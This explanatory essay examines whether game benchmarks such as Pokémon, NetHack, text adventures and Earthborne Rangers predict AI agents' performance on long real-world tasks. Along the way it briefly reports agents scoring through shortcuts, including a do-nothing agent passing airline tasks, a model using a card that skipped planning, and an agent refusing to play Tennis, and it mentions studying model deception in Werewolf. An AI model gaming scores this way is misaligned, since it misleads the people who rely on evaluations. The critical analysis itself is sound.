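# Games as a proxy for real-world AI agent ability, and what happens when game benchmarks become targets

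## What a game benchmark is and what it stands in for

A game benchmark is a test in which an AI system plays one or more games and is scored on its progress, wins, speed or the number of actions it needs. Researchers have had computers play games since the 1950s, first chess and later Atari video games and Go. Many of the systems tested today are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and they play games such as Pokémon, text adventures and the puzzle games built for ARC-AGI-3. Few people need a computer to play Pokémon for them, but the scores draw attention because developers and researchers often read them as a sign of how well the same system would do long, complex work.

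The player in these tests is an agent, an AI system that sees the result of each action before choosing the next. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ (such as a game screen), takes an action aₜ (such as a button press) and collects a numerical reward rₜ. Its history hₜ is the full record so far (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, oₜ). A policy π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of each possible next action, given that history. The best policy maximizes the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ], where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The same definition covers an agent in an office, where an e-mail can be an observation and a reply can be an action.

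To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its notes, offers it tools and carries out its actions. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. A one-shot question benchmark, such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, needs much less software because the model answers each question once, with no further interaction.

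Suppose an agent plays a role-playing game for several days. It explores a large map, builds a team of characters, keeps track of who asked for what and eventually finishes the story. A buyer at a company reads about this and wonders whether the agent could run a month-long office project, such as moving the staff to a new building. The agent would have to collect quotes, book the movers, stay within a budget and rearrange everything when the landlord changes the date. That is real work, meaning a task that people or firms want done for its own sake and that the users of the result judge. The buyer cares about the game only as evidence of a target ability (psychologists call it a construct), roughly the ability to carry a long plan through to the end. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so the game score serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is harder to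 measure.

Testing an agent on a real office move would be more direct, but a botched move is expensive, the company's data are private, and nobody can repeat the same move with a second agent for comparison. Li and colleagues give similar reasons for using simulated settings, and list games as one of eight domains of such settings. Indirect testing is also common outside games. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while about 41% used artificial tasks for at least part of the test. Just over half of the articles included any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

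### Three questions about a proxy

When the buyer asks whether the game is a good proxy, they are asking three questions at once, and a game can do well on one and badly on another.

A test has content validity if it samples the right abilities. In the classic account, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), a tester establishes this by defining a universe of items and sampling systematically from it. Taken literally, that standard rules out the role-playing game, because none of its tasks are office tasks. A defender of the game has to argue instead that it draws on the same abilities as office work, and on enough of them. Bean and colleagues give an example of how a flaw in the sample can go unnoticed. The AIME, a mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's results on it would not predict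 how well the model handles larger numbers. A game could likewise test memory and route-finding but omit the abilities needed to deal with an irritated supplier.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score correlates with an outcome of interest. To study it, a researcher gives the test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and computes the correlation. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, restates this for AI agents as whether a benchmark score predicts performance in deployment. The test's content does not have to match the outcome. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who uses a test with blocks. The employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but the score may predict something the employer does care about. The buyer of the agent is in much the same position, except that the office move is a new situation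 and nobody has a correlation for it. Cronbach and Meehl observed that practical users of tests have to rely on fairly general constructs to forecast new situations, so the buyer must again ask what abilities the game measures.

It also matters whether the buyer wants to rank agents or to know how well they will perform. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Scores like these could be good enough for a buyer who has already decided to use an agent and only has to pick one, but not for a buyer who wants to know whether any of them would finish the project.

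Robustness is whether the link between score and outcome holds when people optimise for the score. A very strong correlation among agents built without the game in mind may vanish once developers train on the game and adjust their harnesses to it. This tendency is usually called Goodhart's law, and it does not always happen. Researchers had tuned their models to ImageNet's public images for years before the rebuilt version appeared, but the newer models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to those images, lost less accuracy on the rebuilt version than the older ones. The researchers who rebuilt the test therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the images, not to the years of tuning.

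### From chess to language models

Games became a yardstick for AI through chess. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, liked the game because its moves and goal were sharply defined and because it was neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Chess also had prestige, and people took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence, so a machine that played well would apparently have to think. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces the best-known defence of this research to 1965, when the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for a correspondence match. Kronrod called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly from which geneticists learned so much about heredity in general. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*,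 the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1989) later explained that geneticists study fruit flies rather than elephants, which are more useful animals, because a generation of flies takes two weeks to breed, thousands fit in a bottle, and they cost little to feed.

Minimax came to dominate computer chess. In this method, the program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. A formula then scores each final position, for instance by counting one point for a pawn and nine for a queen. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will always choose the move that is best for itself and that the opponent will choose the one that is worst for it. Only the formula requires any knowledge of chess. The rest is routine calculation, so a faster computer can do more of it and play better. Shannon had expected such a program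 to be slow and weak, and preferred one that looked only at promising lines, as a grandmaster does. Ensmenger writes that programmers had almost completely given up on that alternative by the early 1970s.

McCarthy described how brute-force search let chess programs pass a test of strategy without having any strategy. Hans Berliner's 1974 dissertation presented an endgame position intended to prove that a program needs a global strategy. A human player sees that the white king should walk around the pawns and capture one from the far side, and that most of Black's moves in the meantime make no difference. In 1989 McCarthy asked several entrants in the world computer chess championship to give the position to their programs. Every program solved it in three to twenty seconds, using brute-force search and a store of positions already examined.

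Eight years later Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM that examined 200 million positions per second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5. Until then chess had to some extent been treated as a representative measure of both human and computer intelligence, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on contests between people and machines. People had hoped that mastering such a complex game would require insights that were useful elsewhere, but *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says it did not. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, explained the mistake in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Psychologists knew that people use reasoning, perception and memory to play chess, and AI researchers expected that a machine would have to use them too. But a machine can take a shortcut that doesn't require those abilities, and in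 the end neither the chess program nor the knowledge used to build it was useful for anything except similar board games.

IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, credits the machine with advances in financial modelling, data mining and drug development. Even by IBM's own account, the useful part was hardware for searching many possibilities in parallel, which falls short of general intelligence. In 1989 McCarthy still thought chess could have been a good fruit fly for AI. He blamed the game less than the people who worked on it, mostly sportsmen and businessmen who wanted to win tournaments or sell chess machines and had little reason to publish how their programs worked.

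One remedy was to test on many games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, offered a common interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. To prevent tailoring, they proposed adjusting a method on a few games, then testing it on new ones, ideally only once. They used five games for tuning and drew fifty others at random for the test. One of their methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but far worse on the rest. In Tennis, none of the learning agents could beat a policy of refusing to play, since an agent that never serves never loses a point. By the time Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed the platform in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Deep Q-Networks, a learning system from the company DeepMind, had become famous through it, and research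 groups were running the test in many different ways. The generality was also limited, because in the original experiments the same method learned each game from scratch, over 5,000 practice rounds, and produced a separate player for each one.

AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Like Deep Blue, it could play only one game, but its defenders have a better case that it brought wider benefits. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win signalled that the techniques for real scientific problems had arrived, and in 2024 Hassabis and a colleague, John Jumper, received a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins. In an interview with Fast Company Middle East (2026), Hassabis called games "a microcosm of something important in real life". Hassabis is hardly a neutral witness,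 but even if his account is right, it was researchers who carried the techniques from Go to biology. AlphaGo itself could not have predicted a protein's structure, whereas the buyer with the office move wants to use the same agent that played the game.

The complaint that a game-playing system is useless for everything else no longer applies when the player is a language model. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini could already draft a letter or fix a program before anyone connected them to a game. In 2025 viewers could watch both models play Pokémon on the streaming site Twitch. NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* reported the event with a comment from the games researcher Julian Togelius, who finds games interesting as tests because they reflect so much of human thinking. Chollet's other point still applies to these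 models, since a task can exercise certain abilities in people without exercising them in a machine.

### The inference in four premises

A score supports a conclusion about anything beyond the test only with further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, where the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. They borrow an image from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, in which the steps of an inference are like the spans of a bridge, and one failed span can bring down the inference even if the others are sound. Kane held that users of standardised tests make at least three such steps. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) lists them as scoring (from performance to score), generalization (from the score to similar tasks) and extrapolation (from those tasks to life outside the test). A later analysis of TOEFL,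 an English test that universities use in admissions, identified six steps.

Small weaknesses in a benchmark can compound. In Caban's rough model of agent benchmarks, a test that loses 30% of its validity at one stage, 20% at the next and 25% at a third keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents the model as a heuristic, and the multiplication assumes that the weaknesses are independent, which real ones need not be. Still, it gives a fair reason to check every stage rather than just one.

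The inference from a game score to real work needs four premises.

1. Long games demand abilities that one-shot questions miss. An agent that forgets what it was doing, or never recovers from a mistake, should fail in the role-playing game even if its exam marks are excellent.
2. Real work needs those abilities. Whatever keeps the agent on course through days of play has to be what would keep it on course through a month of quotes, bookings and changed dates.
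3. The score reflects those abilities. The agent must not have earned it by some other route, as the chess programs did with Berliner's position. Caban cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks that turned up an extreme case, a set of airline-booking tasks on which an agent that did nothing at all passed 38%.
4. The score predicts results elsewhere. Agents that do better in the game should also do better at other long tasks, and for the buyer's purpose a given score should correspond to some definite chance of finishing the project.

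The first two premises make the case for content validity, and the fourth is predictive validity. The inference also requires robustness, meaning that the premises must still hold once people start optimising for the score. If developers train an agent on the game, or design its harness for the game, the buyer is looking at a different kind of agent from the ones used to check the premises.

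## Why a long game may reveal more than a set of questions

In a long job, small mistakes add up, and the agent has to deal with the results of its earlier actions. A test made of separate questions leaves out most of this, so many researchers prefer to watch an agent play a game for hours or days.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose the office move takes 1,000 steps, such as e-mails, bookings and payments, and a single mistake ruins it. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right therefore has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing the move, while one that gets 99.99% right has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance.

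| Chance of getting one step right | Average mistakes on 1,000 separate questions | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 692 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The 99.9% agent usually fails the long task and the 99.99% agent usually completes it, but a test of 1,000 separate questions would barely distinguish them. The weaker agent would make one mistake on average and, by the same calculation, get a perfect score 37% of the time. A couple of errors in the answer key would change the scores by more than the gap between the agents.

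Agents can also fix their mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of them before they do any harm, its chance of success becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ. The 99.9% agent makes a mistake at one step in a thousand. If it repairs 90% of these, only one step in ten thousand leaves an unrepaired mistake, and it too completes the move about 90% of the time. Getting better at repair can therefore help as much as getting better at the steps. A question test usually can't measure repair, because nothing happens after a wrong answer.

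The steps of a real task are rarely independent, and mistakes often come in groups. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes weaker language models that made a small tactical error in a Pokémon battle and then compounded it, losing battles they could still have won. Suppose mistakes always came in groups of ten. An agent that got 99.9% of its steps right would then have one group in about every ten runs of 1,000 steps, and about 90% of its runs would contain no mistakes, compared with 37% if mistakes were independent. But an agent in the middle of a series of mistakes is probably less likely to notice what went wrong.

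Steps also differ in difficulty. If 999 steps are trivial and the agent gets the remaining one right 37% of the time, its chance of success is again 37%, but a single question about the hard step would reveal as much as the whole task. Many mistakes also do little harm. A wrong turn in a Pokémon cave, for example, may waste only a few minutes. The formula explains why small differences in reliability can matter a lot over a long task, but it can't convert exam marks into a chance of finishing a game.

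*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) tested long plans without any interaction. A model read a description of a role-playing world and wrote a complete plan to craft an item or defeat a monster, which a simulator then ran. The easiest tasks took about 40 actions on average and the hardest more than 900. Most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did worse as the tasks got harder. Across the nine main difficulty levels, Grok 4 succeeded on 92% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning switched on, succeeded on 44%. These results fit the arithmetic but don't confirm it, because the harder tasks had more separate subtasks (about 41, up from about 6) as well as more actions. Mining the same ore fifty times also counts as fifty actions, although it takes only one decision.

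### What interaction adds

In HeroBench the model has all the facts from the start, but the agent in charge of the office move has to find out which movers are free, remember which ones it has booked, decide whether to settle the date or the budget first, and notice when the landlord's latest e-mail contradicts its plan. A game can require all of this because what the agent sees next depends on what it has done so far.

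*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) tested language models on six games. The shortest tasks took about ten turns, while NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, can take 100,000. In one text game, agents had to explore a house to find a coin, but they often went back to rooms they had already searched and missed other areas entirely. The harness showed the model only its last 16 observations, so what looks like poor exploration may be the result of having no record of the earlier rooms.

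The NetHack results are harder to dismiss. Models often died from eating rotten food, or left the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game. When researchers asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly said that both were fatal. The models would have earned full marks for this knowledge on a question test, and researchers could see only in the games that the models didn't act on it. In November 2024 the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got about 1.5% of the way through NetHack.

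*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. People can need more than 30 hours to finish one. The models had no notepad or map, but at each of up to 500 steps they received the full history of the game, which could exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They still lost track. In *Zork I*, models wrote that they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio when they had left it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used on the way up, which were still in the history. As the history grew, models also became more likely to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, and some walked in loops.

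In August 2025 the best model in TextQuests, GPT-5, got 38% of the way through the games on average, and 70% with Infocom's official hint booklets. The hints didn't shorten the history the model had to follow, so much of the missing progress probably came from the difficulty of the puzzles and not from losing track of events over a long game.

Pokémon runs have produced the most colourful failures. Karten and colleagues found that different families of models tended to go wrong in different ways:

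- Claude models kept acting on a false statement once it had entered their record of the game.
- Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals.
- GPT models stuck to a poor plan for hours or even days.
- Qwen models got caught up in calculating damage, and kept rechecking basic facts while the battle went on.

The list describes tendencies and gives no frequencies, but other observers reported similar behavior. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it played Pokémon Red in the spring of 2025. David Hershey, who led the project at Anthropic, said the model would make a guess and then make bad decisions for hours because of it. At one point it escaped from a cave called Mt. Moon by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which returned it to a nearby Pokémon Center. It then wrongly concluded that it had found the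 way through the cave and deleted its notes on it.

Some of these failures can appear in runs shorter than several days. Karten and colleagues saw panic-like behavior in models after a small error in battles of about 20 to 100 turns, and a NetHack player can eat rotten food within minutes. The run only needs to be long enough for an early mistake to affect what the agent faces later.

### Newer agents

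Most of those runs used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better. Hershey told Engadget that a few new skills might be enough for Claude to beat Pokémon, and that the game would then no longer be very interesting as a benchmark. Claude later beat it. According to the essay *on getting unstuck*, Claude got steadily better at remembering things, finding its way and avoiding tunnel vision, with some help from better tools, until it was just good enough to finish. There was no single breakthrough, and Claude still got stuck a lot.

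*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a more direct test of whether agents learn from their mistakes. Agents played the card-based board game Earthborne Rangers ten or thirty times in a row. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agents could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted, so they could experiment in the earlier ones without hurting their final score. In July 2026 their scores stayed roughly flat. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 incurred 2.1 points of fatigue (the game's version of damage) per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few of the available decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

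A few months later the results were quite different. Epoch AI's tracking page for the benchmark, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have averaged above the median human player and occasionally matched the best. Astra's first results relied on a card that let it bypass much of the planning, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch now scores new models with that card removed from the game. Agents also began to benefit from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

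The failures of 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the agents a company could use today, but better evidence about the tests. Phan and colleagues point out that the models of 2025 already scored near the top of many academic benchmarks, yet the same models could not find their way back down a cliff.

### What the advocates say

Hershey's job was to help Anthropic's customers build agents, and he wanted to see how Claude handled situations "where it needs to work over a very long period of time". He didn't give Claude a route to follow because he already knew that it was good at following instructions. In Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*, Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar argument. He says that traditional benchmarks evaluate answers to individual questions, whereas in Pokémon one can follow a model's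 reasoning, decisions and progress towards a goal over a long period. He considers this a closer analogy to the tasks people now use AI for.

Developers have also used the games to improve their agents. According to Digi.no's *Nå blir KI-modeller satt på harde prøver*, a Norwegian news report, Hershey credits such tests with helping Anthropic develop a memory system that lets Claude keep track of what it learns during play. That is useful, but it also means the game had begun to shape the agents it was supposed to test.

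Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* makes a broader case for games. In August 2025 it introduced Game Arena, a platform run by Google's subsidiary Kaggle on which models play against one another. It argues that games are useful because they have a clear winner, require planning and adaptation, and get harder as the opponents improve. It also compares planning and adapting under pressure in a game to the thinking that people need for hard problems in science and business. The first game was chess. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explained that Google DeepMind was adding poker and Werewolf because people in the real world rarely have all the information that a chess player has. In Werewolf, villagers talk to work out which players are secretly werewolves. Kelly argues that this tests the communication and negotiation that agents will need in companies.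 It also lets researchers study how well a model deceives others or detects deception, without harming anyone.

Chess gives little support to the argument about long tasks, because a game usually lasts some dozens of moves and the position is always on the board, so the player has little to remember. Poker and Werewolf add hidden information, but a single hand or round is also short. These advocates draw analogies between games and work but don't measure how closely the two are related. Anthropic and Google also both sell the models they showcase.

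Poor vision may also account for some of the failures. NYU Tandon's Togelius says that a language model playing a game must first work out what the pixels mean, and Engadget names poor vision as one of the main reasons Claude struggled with Pokémon. In BALROG, GPT-4o made 32% progress on average when it received only text and 23% when it also received an image. An agent that keeps walking into a wall may have a good plan but be unable to tell where the wall is. Epoch chose a game that an agent can play almost entirely through text partly to rule out this explanation.

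### Games compared with other long tasks

Long tasks outside games, such as fixing a fault in a large program or comparing suppliers on a dozen websites, also require an agent to gather information, remember what it has done and recover from mistakes. Karten and colleagues say that the failures they saw do not appear in coding and mathematics benchmarks, where the questions are independent. That may be true of short exercises, but an agent that works on one program for several hours could get stuck in the same ways. This is a reason to prefer extended tasks to single questions, but not to prefer a game to extended real work. The buyer with the office move would learn more from a realistic set of office projects, if anyone could build one.

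In 2024 the advocates of games could reply that other tests were too short. Paglieri and colleagues wrote that existing agent benchmarks, which covered office chores, websites and software faults, involved no more than a few dozen rounds of interaction. *TextQuests* (2025), the Hugging Face post introducing the Infocom tests, describes a choice between real environments that test a limited set of skills and simulated worlds that an agent can explore freely. The argument that other tests are too short is now much weaker. By 2026, as Karten and colleagues note, people were running coding agents around the clock, and the evaluator METR measures the length of the software tasks that agents can complete.

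Exploration can also be tested without a game. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, in which an agent controls a simulated robot and must build a given structure from blocks. The harder tasks require the agent to form a hypothesis, test it and learn from the result. Agents based on models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash put some blocks in place, but the researchers found that they largely lacked these abilities.

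The remaining case for games is mostly that they make good experiments. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) lists low cost, repeatable conditions, a clear right answer and human results for comparison. A program can check whether the player has earned a badge, while a person would have to judge whether an office move went well. Testers can also run many copies of a game at once and easily adjust the difficulty, either by adding steps, as in HeroBench, or by choosing a stronger opponent.

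Human results are especially useful once agents can finish a game. In the SpeedrunBench tests, three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, so a test that only recorded whether they reached it would have rated them equally. Claude Opus 5 took about 160,000 frames (the individual images the game displays), GPT-5.6 Sol about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 about 477,000. The human record is about 40,000, so even the fastest model took about four times as long. No such records existed for Earthborne Rangers, so Epoch had to recruit 15 people at $30 an hour for up to 60 hours each.

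These advantages have limits. A game's own score can be misleading, because designers often award points for exploring rather than for getting closer to the end. Phan and colleagues replaced Infocom's points with a list of essential puzzles and milestones, and Paglieri and colleagues created a new measure of progress for NetHack. Long runs also get expensive. Karten and colleagues ended their Pokémon route at the first gym leader to keep costs reasonable. Paglieri and colleagues considered showing the models recorded human games as examples, but decided against it because a single NetHack game could take up 700,000 tokens.

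Software tasks share many of these advantages, since a program can test the agent's code and restore the original files between attempts. The clearest remaining difference is that a tester can choose a game whose rules the agent has never practised. Most leading models have been trained heavily on code, so a good result on a programming task may reflect experience as much as an ability to handle something new. Epoch chose Earthborne Rangers because it is obscure, and the BALROG games generate new levels each time, so an agent is unlikely to meet the same one twice. Epoch thinks that focused training could plausibly improve scores on such games, and that AI companies have probably not made it a priority.

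## How games differ from real work, and whether that matters

Much of what makes games convenient for testing also makes them unlike real work. A game's rules stay the same throughout, and its goal is usually stated. The player sees the effect of each move almost at once and can easily try again after losing. The player has no colleagues to consult or clients to satisfy, and nobody disputes the result. In an office move, by contrast, the landlord might change the date, the director might ask only for a "smooth" transition, and the movers might take three days to answer an email. The company can't simply undo a lease it has signed, and the finance department and the staff may never agree on whether the move went well.

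Tests built from software tasks have similar gaps. METR (2026) writes that its tasks are all self-contained and that none involves a back-and-forth with a person, although most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Agents did much worse on messier tasks, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes some of the differences from real work that METR listed: few tasks required careful use of a limited resource, very few punished a single mistake, and the environment usually stayed the same unless the agent changed it.

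Some games have the features that METR's tasks lack. In NetHack, the player can starve, and death is permanent. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then write down their moves, and are free to break their promises. In Factorio, the player mines ore and builds an automated factory on an alien planet. Games therefore differ from one another as well as from a real software project.

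| Task | Rules | Goal | Feedback | Retries | Other people | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red | Fixed, mostly explained during play | Stated: win eight badges and beat the champion | Seconds in a battle, hours between badges | Cheap: a defeat costs money and a walk back | None, only scripted characters | Badges and the final victory |
| NetHack | Fixed, but players discover many by accident | Stated: find an amulet and escape with it | After every move, though some mistakes do harm much later | None: death ends the game, and the next dungeon is usually different | None | Escape with the amulet |
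| Diplomacy | Fixed and short | Stated: control 18 of 34 supply centers | After each round, though a lie may take longer to surface | None within a game | Six rivals, any of whom may be an ally | Supply centers, or an agreed draw |
| Factorio | Fixed, explained during play | Launch a rocket, then whatever the player likes | Constant production figures | Cheap: rebuild, or load an earlier save | Optional | A launch, or output per minute |
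| An ARC-AGI-3 game | Fixed but undisclosed | Undisclosed | A new board after each action | Often an undo or restart, but extra actions lower the score | None | Levels completed and actions used |
| Software project | Change with tools, laws and budgets | Often vague, and open to renegotiation | Minutes for a code test, months for users' reactions | Easy for code, impossible for a lost customer | Colleagues, managers and clients | Developers, clients and users may disagree |

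All five games have fixed rules and a result that nobody can dispute. In every other column, at least one game is fairly close to the software project, but no game is close in all of them. Diplomacy involves other people, for example, but a player's allies are more likely than colleagues to be secretly working against them.

Of the differences between games and real work, a game's undisputed result is the hardest to remove, because testers want a program to do the scoring. METR points out that developers can train on any task a program can score. A tester who wants an automatic test that doesn't overestimate performance at real work therefore has the difficult job of building a more realistic setting than AI companies have built for themselves.

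### Progress that the player cannot lose

Critics of Pokémon as a test also object that players can't lose progress. Badges and victories over gym leaders are permanent, so the story only moves forward. Each obstacle is a fairly self-contained fight or maze, so an agent with a reasonable chance of blundering through each one will eventually finish the game without having planned a route through it. On this view, the game provides the long-term structure, and finishing it shows only that the agent can solve separate problems in an order the designers chose.

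Losing progress after a failure could greatly increase the number of attempts a game takes. Suppose a game has eight obstacles, and a player gets past each with probability q on any attempt. The game takes 8/q attempts on average if the player keeps all progress, and (q⁻⁸ − 1)/(1 − q) if every failure sends the player back to the beginning.

| Chance of passing an obstacle | Average attempts if the player keeps all progress | Average attempts if every failure means starting over |
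|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 510 |
| 90% | 9 | 13 |

The stronger player finishes less than twice as fast as the weaker one when players keep their progress after a failure, but nearly forty times as fast when every failure means starting over. A forgiving game can therefore hide differences in reliability that would matter a great deal in less forgiving work. If testers count only badges and set no time limit, the two players get the same score.

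In practice, it is hard to blunder through Pokémon. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's public runs in early 2025. On the second run, the model took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon. The run ended after 35,000 actions because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but Claude kept walking in circles and entering the same buildings, so more attempts didn't help. The post originally said that random button presses had finished the game, but its author later withdrew the claim because those runs had involved some human direction. A commenter also argued that truly random play would take an absurd amount of time.

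The post's comments also complicate the comparison with people. One commenter remembered getting stuck as a child in the first room of Pokémon Red, where the player has to stand on a mat and press down to leave. Another, who had helped to test games, said that games feel intuitive only because developers watch people play and fix the places where they get stuck. Critics could also argue that Pokémon's designers decided what the player must do and in what order, then worked hard to make sure children could follow it, while nobody does this for a real task such as an office move.

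NetHack is a useful comparison with ARC-AGI-3's public games because NetHack players can lose everything, while players of the public games can often undo a move or restart. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both, using a harness that writes every observation and action to a log the agent can search with code. In NetHack, the best first game, by GPT-5.6, scored 25.7%, meaning that about a quarter of the human players who got equally far went on to win. In ARC-AGI-3's public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 97.4%, counting the better of two attempts.

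The critics would expect a gap like this, but permanent death is only one possible reason for it. The two results come from different models, and the choice of model matters a lot. GPT-5.5 averaged only 41.2% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, though with a tighter limit on actions. The percentages also measure different things. The games differ in length too, since a game of NetHack can take more than 10,000 actions, while agents completed some of the ARC-AGI-3 games in about 200. NetHack is also difficult to control. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.6% when it could use ready-made skills and 1.8% when it had to choose each basic action itself. A cleaner test would give the same agent the same game with and without permanent death. NetHack's explore mode makes this possible by letting the player decline to die.

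Fox and colleagues tested retries in one experiment, in which agents played the same dungeon five times in a row and could learn from their own deaths. Some agents could search a log of their earlier games, while others had only the notes they had chosen to write. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five scores averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. With Kimi K3, it averaged 11.3% and 5.1%. Both groups had five attempts, so much of the benefit came from having a full record of earlier mistakes. An agent that ruins an office move would also have such a record, but it couldn't try the same move again.

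Most real work falls between Pokémon and NetHack in how easily mistakes can be undone. An agent can rebook a van, but it can't recover documents that someone has shredded on its instructions. METR adds that some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Success in a game that allows unlimited attempts is weak evidence that an agent is that reliable.

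### Can an unrepresentative test still predict?

Someone could accept all of these objections and still trust game scores. Bean and colleagues distinguish face validity, whether a test looks like a fair representation of the ability in question, from predictive validity, whether its scores predict performance elsewhere. The objections so far mostly concern how games look and which abilities they leave out. The same objections would apply to the employer's test with blocks, which can still be useful.

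People's video game scores can also track their scores on standard ability tests. In *Intelligence and video games* (2019), Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues had 134 students play ten games, including Splatoon and Space Invaders, and take six standard tests of reasoning, spatial ability and speed. They estimated one general factor from the game scores, meaning whatever those scores had in common, and another from the test scores. The two factors correlated at 0.79, so each accounts for about 62% of the variation in the other.

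Single games did much less well, with scores that correlated at between 0.19 and 0.60 with scores on one test of abstract reasoning. The researchers had reviewed more than thirty games and excluded any that depended mainly on vocabulary or memory. Each student played for about three hours in total, and over 90% of them didn't know the games. The study therefore supports using a varied set of short, unfamiliar games, which is quite different from watching an agent spend days on Pokémon.

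The choice of games also matters. An earlier study by Quiroga's group found a correlation of 0.93, but it used brain-training games, which *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence* (2017) describes as similar to intelligence tests in the form of a game. The 2017 paper used a popular online game that nobody had selected or altered for the purpose, and found a correlation of 0.44 between players' rank and their fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems). *Checking Different Video Game Mechanics to Assess Cognitive Abilities* gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the usual range.

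These studies compare games with other tests, whereas an employer wants to know about work. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, note that general cognitive ability is a reliable predictor of how well people do their jobs. It is tempting to conclude that if games predict intelligence and intelligence predicts work, then games predict work, but correlations don't always combine like this. If game scores have a correlation of a with intelligence, and intelligence has a correlation of b with job performance, then the correlation between game scores and job performance can be anywhere in the range

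ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.79 and an assumed b of 0.5, the correlation between game scores and job performance could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.93. If intelligence is the only thing that games and the job have in common, the correlation is ab, or about 0.40. Finding the actual value requires measuring it. Quiroga and colleagues cite one study that compared game scores with results outside the laboratory. Scores in Space Matrix, a game that psychologists designed as a test, correlated at 0.32 to 0.35 with school grades in English and mathematics, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in grades.

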